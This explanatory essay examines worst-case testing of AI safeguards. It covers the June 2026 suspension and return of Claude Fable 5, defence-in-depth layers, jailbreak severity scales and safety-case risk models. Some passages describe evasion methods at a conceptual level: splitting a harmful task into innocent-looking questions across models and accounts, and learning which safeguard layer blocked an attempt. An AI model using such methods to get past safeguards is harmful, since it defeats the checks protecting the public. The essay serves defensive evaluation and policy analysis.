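Worst-case testing is good for finding a system's weaknesses but a poor pass mark for a deployed system. Attackers have eventually broken nearly every language-model safeguard they studied hard, so almost none would pass a strict worst-case standard. That standard also treats a bypass that gives attackers nothing new the same as one that could help thousands of people break into computer networks. A dispute over that difference took a leading AI model offline for more than two weeks in June 2026.

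### Do real attackers stay within the budget?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, but found no compelling example. The attackers they could identify had much more freedom.

- Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers will put up with heavy cropping or a wide border.
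- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement and a malware author needs a working program, but both can build their input from scratch.
- A banned person trying to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard can wear any disguise that looks like a real face.
- A thief can show a stolen phone's face lock anything at all.

The most common example in the research was a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars already have to cope with missing signs because the wind sometimes blows them down. Robust image classifiers usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images, so a classifier that resists invisible changes could make a car less safe by recognising fewer ordinary signs.

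The usual distance measures also match human perception poorly. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most pictures these measures count it as a large change.

Robust accuracy is only partly a worst-case measure, because it averages over randomly chosen inputs. A classifier with 74% robust accuracy fails on 26% of test pictures, and an attacker who can choose the picture needs only one of them. The standard test can therefore be too lenient about the choice of input, even when it is too strict about the size of the change.

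### Do real attackers need advanced methods?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined a security company's detector for phishing websites, fake pages that steal passwords and other private information. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

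Apruzzese and colleagues offer an economic explanation. They argue that attackers choose the method that works with the least money and effort, while researchers often measure other things. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars and none counted people's time.

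*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients, and its operators don't let them query it, so most defences against gradient attacks add a lot of overhead and achieve little.

However, this evidence leaves out more successful attacks, because the 9,000 phishing pages were the ones the detector was unsure about. If an attack had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, nobody would have sent that page for review. Public incident reports may miss such attacks too, because victims rarely learn how an attacker designed a file. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their own claim that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

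Attackers can also find the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file, keeps the best one and repeats. A test that uses gradients can find such weaknesses faster than this attacker, so it remains useful even if real attackers never use gradients.

### What an average can hide

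Worst-case testing matters most when attackers can copy each other. If 1,000 people try to jailbreak a model and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, we should expect one success if nobody shares a method. But there is a 63% chance that at least one person succeeds, and if that person posts the method online, all 1,000 can use it. Sharing therefore raises the expected number of successful attackers to about 632. A method found on one model can also work on another. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that worked directly on leading ones.

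A low average success rate can also hide one attack that nearly always works. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7%, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the model has such a weakness.

Today's attackers are also an unreliable guide to future ones. They may use simple tricks because these still work, and could switch to better methods once a defence blocks those tricks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes the general point that defences have to withstand attacks nobody has developed yet.

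The critics and defenders of worst-case testing disagree less than they seem to. Gilmer and colleagues object mainly to unrealistic limits on the attacker, which is compatible with searching thoroughly for the worst a realistic attacker could do. It is harder to decide how to respond when the search finds a successful attack, as it nearly always does.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also gave a small number of trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12 the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

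The directive followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reported that the government had national-security concerns about the models' cybersecurity abilities. Other governments shared the broader concern, and the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance warned that leading models could soon get past current cybersecurity practices, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*.

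Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities, so it was reasonable to worry about how much further any bypass could go.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in thousands of hours, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, leading companies could hardly release any new models. The UK AI Security Institute's findings support this argument, since it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

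Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

This is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it doesn't show the most that someone could obtain with the same technique. Anthropic's description of the case as minor is also debatable. A list Anthropic published in July puts exploit development among the "high-risk dual use" activities that Fable 5 should block. The company also had a strong commercial interest in calling the case minor, although it says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

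Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier worked against the known attack, but the 99% figure doesn't measure how well it would work against someone who adapted the technique.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but even a small one could affect many people. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious and a classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of the others. It would block about 100 more harmless requests for every malicious one. Some of the people affected would be security workers trying to protect their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says companies must weigh the benefits to defenders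 when deciding which safeguards are sufficient, but a measure that counts only successful attacks does not include those benefits.

### When extra layers help

Anthropic's strategy for Fable 5 was defence in depth, which combines different kinds of imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Most of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model.

| Layer | How it helps | On a copy someone has downloaded |
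|---|---|---|
| Wide blocking margin | blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so a small error is less likely to let a harmful one through | the user can leave out the classifier |
| Monitoring | finds suspicious patterns after the event | the developer can't see the requests |
| Account bans | force an attacker to start again with a new account | there is no account to ban |
| Fast repair | shortens the time for which a jailbreak works | the old copy stays as it was |

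Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and those above 80 are harmful. If the classifier blocks only requests that score above 80, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 10 can get a harmful request with a score of 85 through. If the developer creates a wide margin by lowering the threshold to 50, the same jailbreak no longer gets any harmful request through, because the attacker needs to lower the score by more than 30. But the classifier then also blocks harmless requests that score between 50 and 80.

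Several layers can multiply an attacker's difficulty. If each of three layers stops 90% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past them all. But suppose a share s of attacks exploits a weakness common to every layer, while each other attack has a chance q of passing any one of n layers. Then

share that passes every layer = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

If s is 5% and each of the three layers still stops 90% of attacks overall, q is about 5.3% and just over 5% of attacks get past all three layers. Fifty times as many attacks succeed as with independent layers, and adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

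Layers that judge each request separately can share such a weakness. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers an attacker who divides a harmful task into questions that look innocent. A capable model with safeguards answers the hard questions, and a weaker model without safeguards can help with the rest. The refusal training, the classifier and a monitor that reads one request at a time could all miss the attack. A monitor that looks at an account's whole history is more likely to catch it, unless the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts.

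How hard a system is to attack also depends on what it reveals to the attacker. Suppose each of three independent layers lets through one attempt in 100, and an attacker learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. Success would take a million attempts on average. If the system reveals which layer blocked each attempt, the attacker may be able to get past one layer at a time and keep the parts that work. That could take about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all. Fable 5 tells users when it blocks a request, which is fair to honest users but also helps an attacker learn.

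Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, uses layers that all combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The result depends on several layers and doesn't appear immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer made an attack fail.

Monitoring and repair limit the damage after the other layers fail. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. It also opened a reporting programme for outside researchers and announced a team to watch the key reporting channels around the clock. If 100 people a day use a shared jailbreak, fixing it after two days limits it to 200 uses, compared with 3,000 after a month. But a fix can't take back what the model has already given an attacker, and bans work only if the developer notices the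 misuse.

Fast repair also requires the developer to hear about a jailbreak and agree that it matters. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement among member companies to share jailbreaks and other weaknesses, but only with one another. Outside researchers have less influence. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that companies dispute the severity of findings even from his organisation, FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them. He adds that they set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

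### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The Fable 5 dispute was partly about severity, which the company and the government had no agreed way to measure. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that uses four criteria to rate cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
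- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which the assessors may raise but not lower. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, even if it is broad, easy to use and public. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, this rule would put those outputs at level 0.

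Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

Judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to what is already available makes sense for deciding which one to fix first, since blocking it on one model achieves little if attackers can use another. It is less helpful for tracking the total danger, because every new model, including the developer's own, raises the baseline. Each developer could truthfully report that its jailbreaks add little while attackers' overall abilities keep growing.

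In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* had already drawn the comparison after Anthropic's announcement in June.

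Jailbreaks are harder to rate than ordinary software flaws. An ordinary flaw usually affects particular versions of a program until a patch removes it, whereas a jailbreak may work only some of the time, and a slight variation of it may still work after a fix. A severity score also doesn't measure how likely attackers are to use the weakness.

These ratings can help a regulator decide how urgently a company should respond to a known jailbreak. They don't measure how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered, so a low rating for every reported jailbreak is weak evidence that a model is safe to release. The ratings also depend on who assigns them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight. If such a body controlled the ratings, a regulator would need an independent way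 to check them.

Other measures apply to the whole model. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, proposes a "Resilience Gap", which is the share of acceptable answers under normal conditions minus the share under attack. A model that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 points, while one that falls from 50% to 45% has a gap of 5 points. The second model behaves worse in both conditions despite its smaller gap, so a regulator needs both scores as well as the gap. The test uses publicly known jailbreaks, which makes models easier to compare but gives little evidence of how a model would handle new attacks.

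Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also counts whether models answer harmless requests. It combines four public tests with a new test of common adversarial techniques. A model can't get a good score by refusing everything, so the index is useful for spotting excessive caution. The index still can't rule out a rare attack with serious consequences.

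### Turning attack time into risk

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release also needs to know how much harm to expect. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes a model that estimates risk from the effort needed to get past safeguards.

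1. Estimate the existing risk without the AI system, from how long it takes to cause the harm and how many people would be willing to spend that long.
2. Estimate the risk with the system deployed, using tests to find how much extra time its safeguards would cost an attacker.
3. Subtract the first estimate from the second to get the added risk.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose 64 people a year would attempt some attack if it took no time, and every extra 100 hours of work makes half of them give up. The number of attempts is then

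attempts = 64 / 2^(hours / 100)

Without AI, the attack takes 600 hours, and one person a year attempts it. An AI model without safeguards cuts the work to 200 hours, and 16 people attempt it. If getting past the safeguards adds 300 hours, the total is 500 hours and two people attempt it. The guarded model adds one attempt a year, compared with 15 for the unguarded one. Multiplying the added attempts by each one's chance of success and the harm it would do gives the added risk.

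If getting past the safeguards takes only 30 hours, the number of attempts rises to about 13. If someone publishes a working jailbreak and the developer doesn't fix it, the extra time falls almost to zero and the number returns to 16. A regulator can therefore use the model to estimate how much the risk would fall with faster repairs or better monitoring.

The result can still be badly wrong. A safety case that treats a test team's attack time as the minimum will understate the risk, though novices may need longer than the team did. The number of people willing to attempt a serious attack is also very uncertain, because few have happened. A safety case makes these assumptions visible so that a regulator can challenge them, but its final number can be misleadingly precise.

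### Copies beyond the developer's control

Attackers can choose among models, so strong safeguards on one model help less if another with similar abilities is easy to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood tests that cheaply broke two other leading models. The developers of the two broken models could at least improve their safeguards and ban some attackers.

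Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't do this for copies people already have. They can release a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one. They also can't monitor private copies, and users can remove a separate classifier or train the model to stop refusing.

A severity rating can warn people about a jailbreak in an open-weight model, but the developer can't patch every copy. A safety case for such a model can't rely on bans or patches, and should assume that some users will remove the refusal training. The most relevant test for a regulator therefore measures what the model can do without safeguards. The developer has to run this test before release, while it can still withhold the weights.
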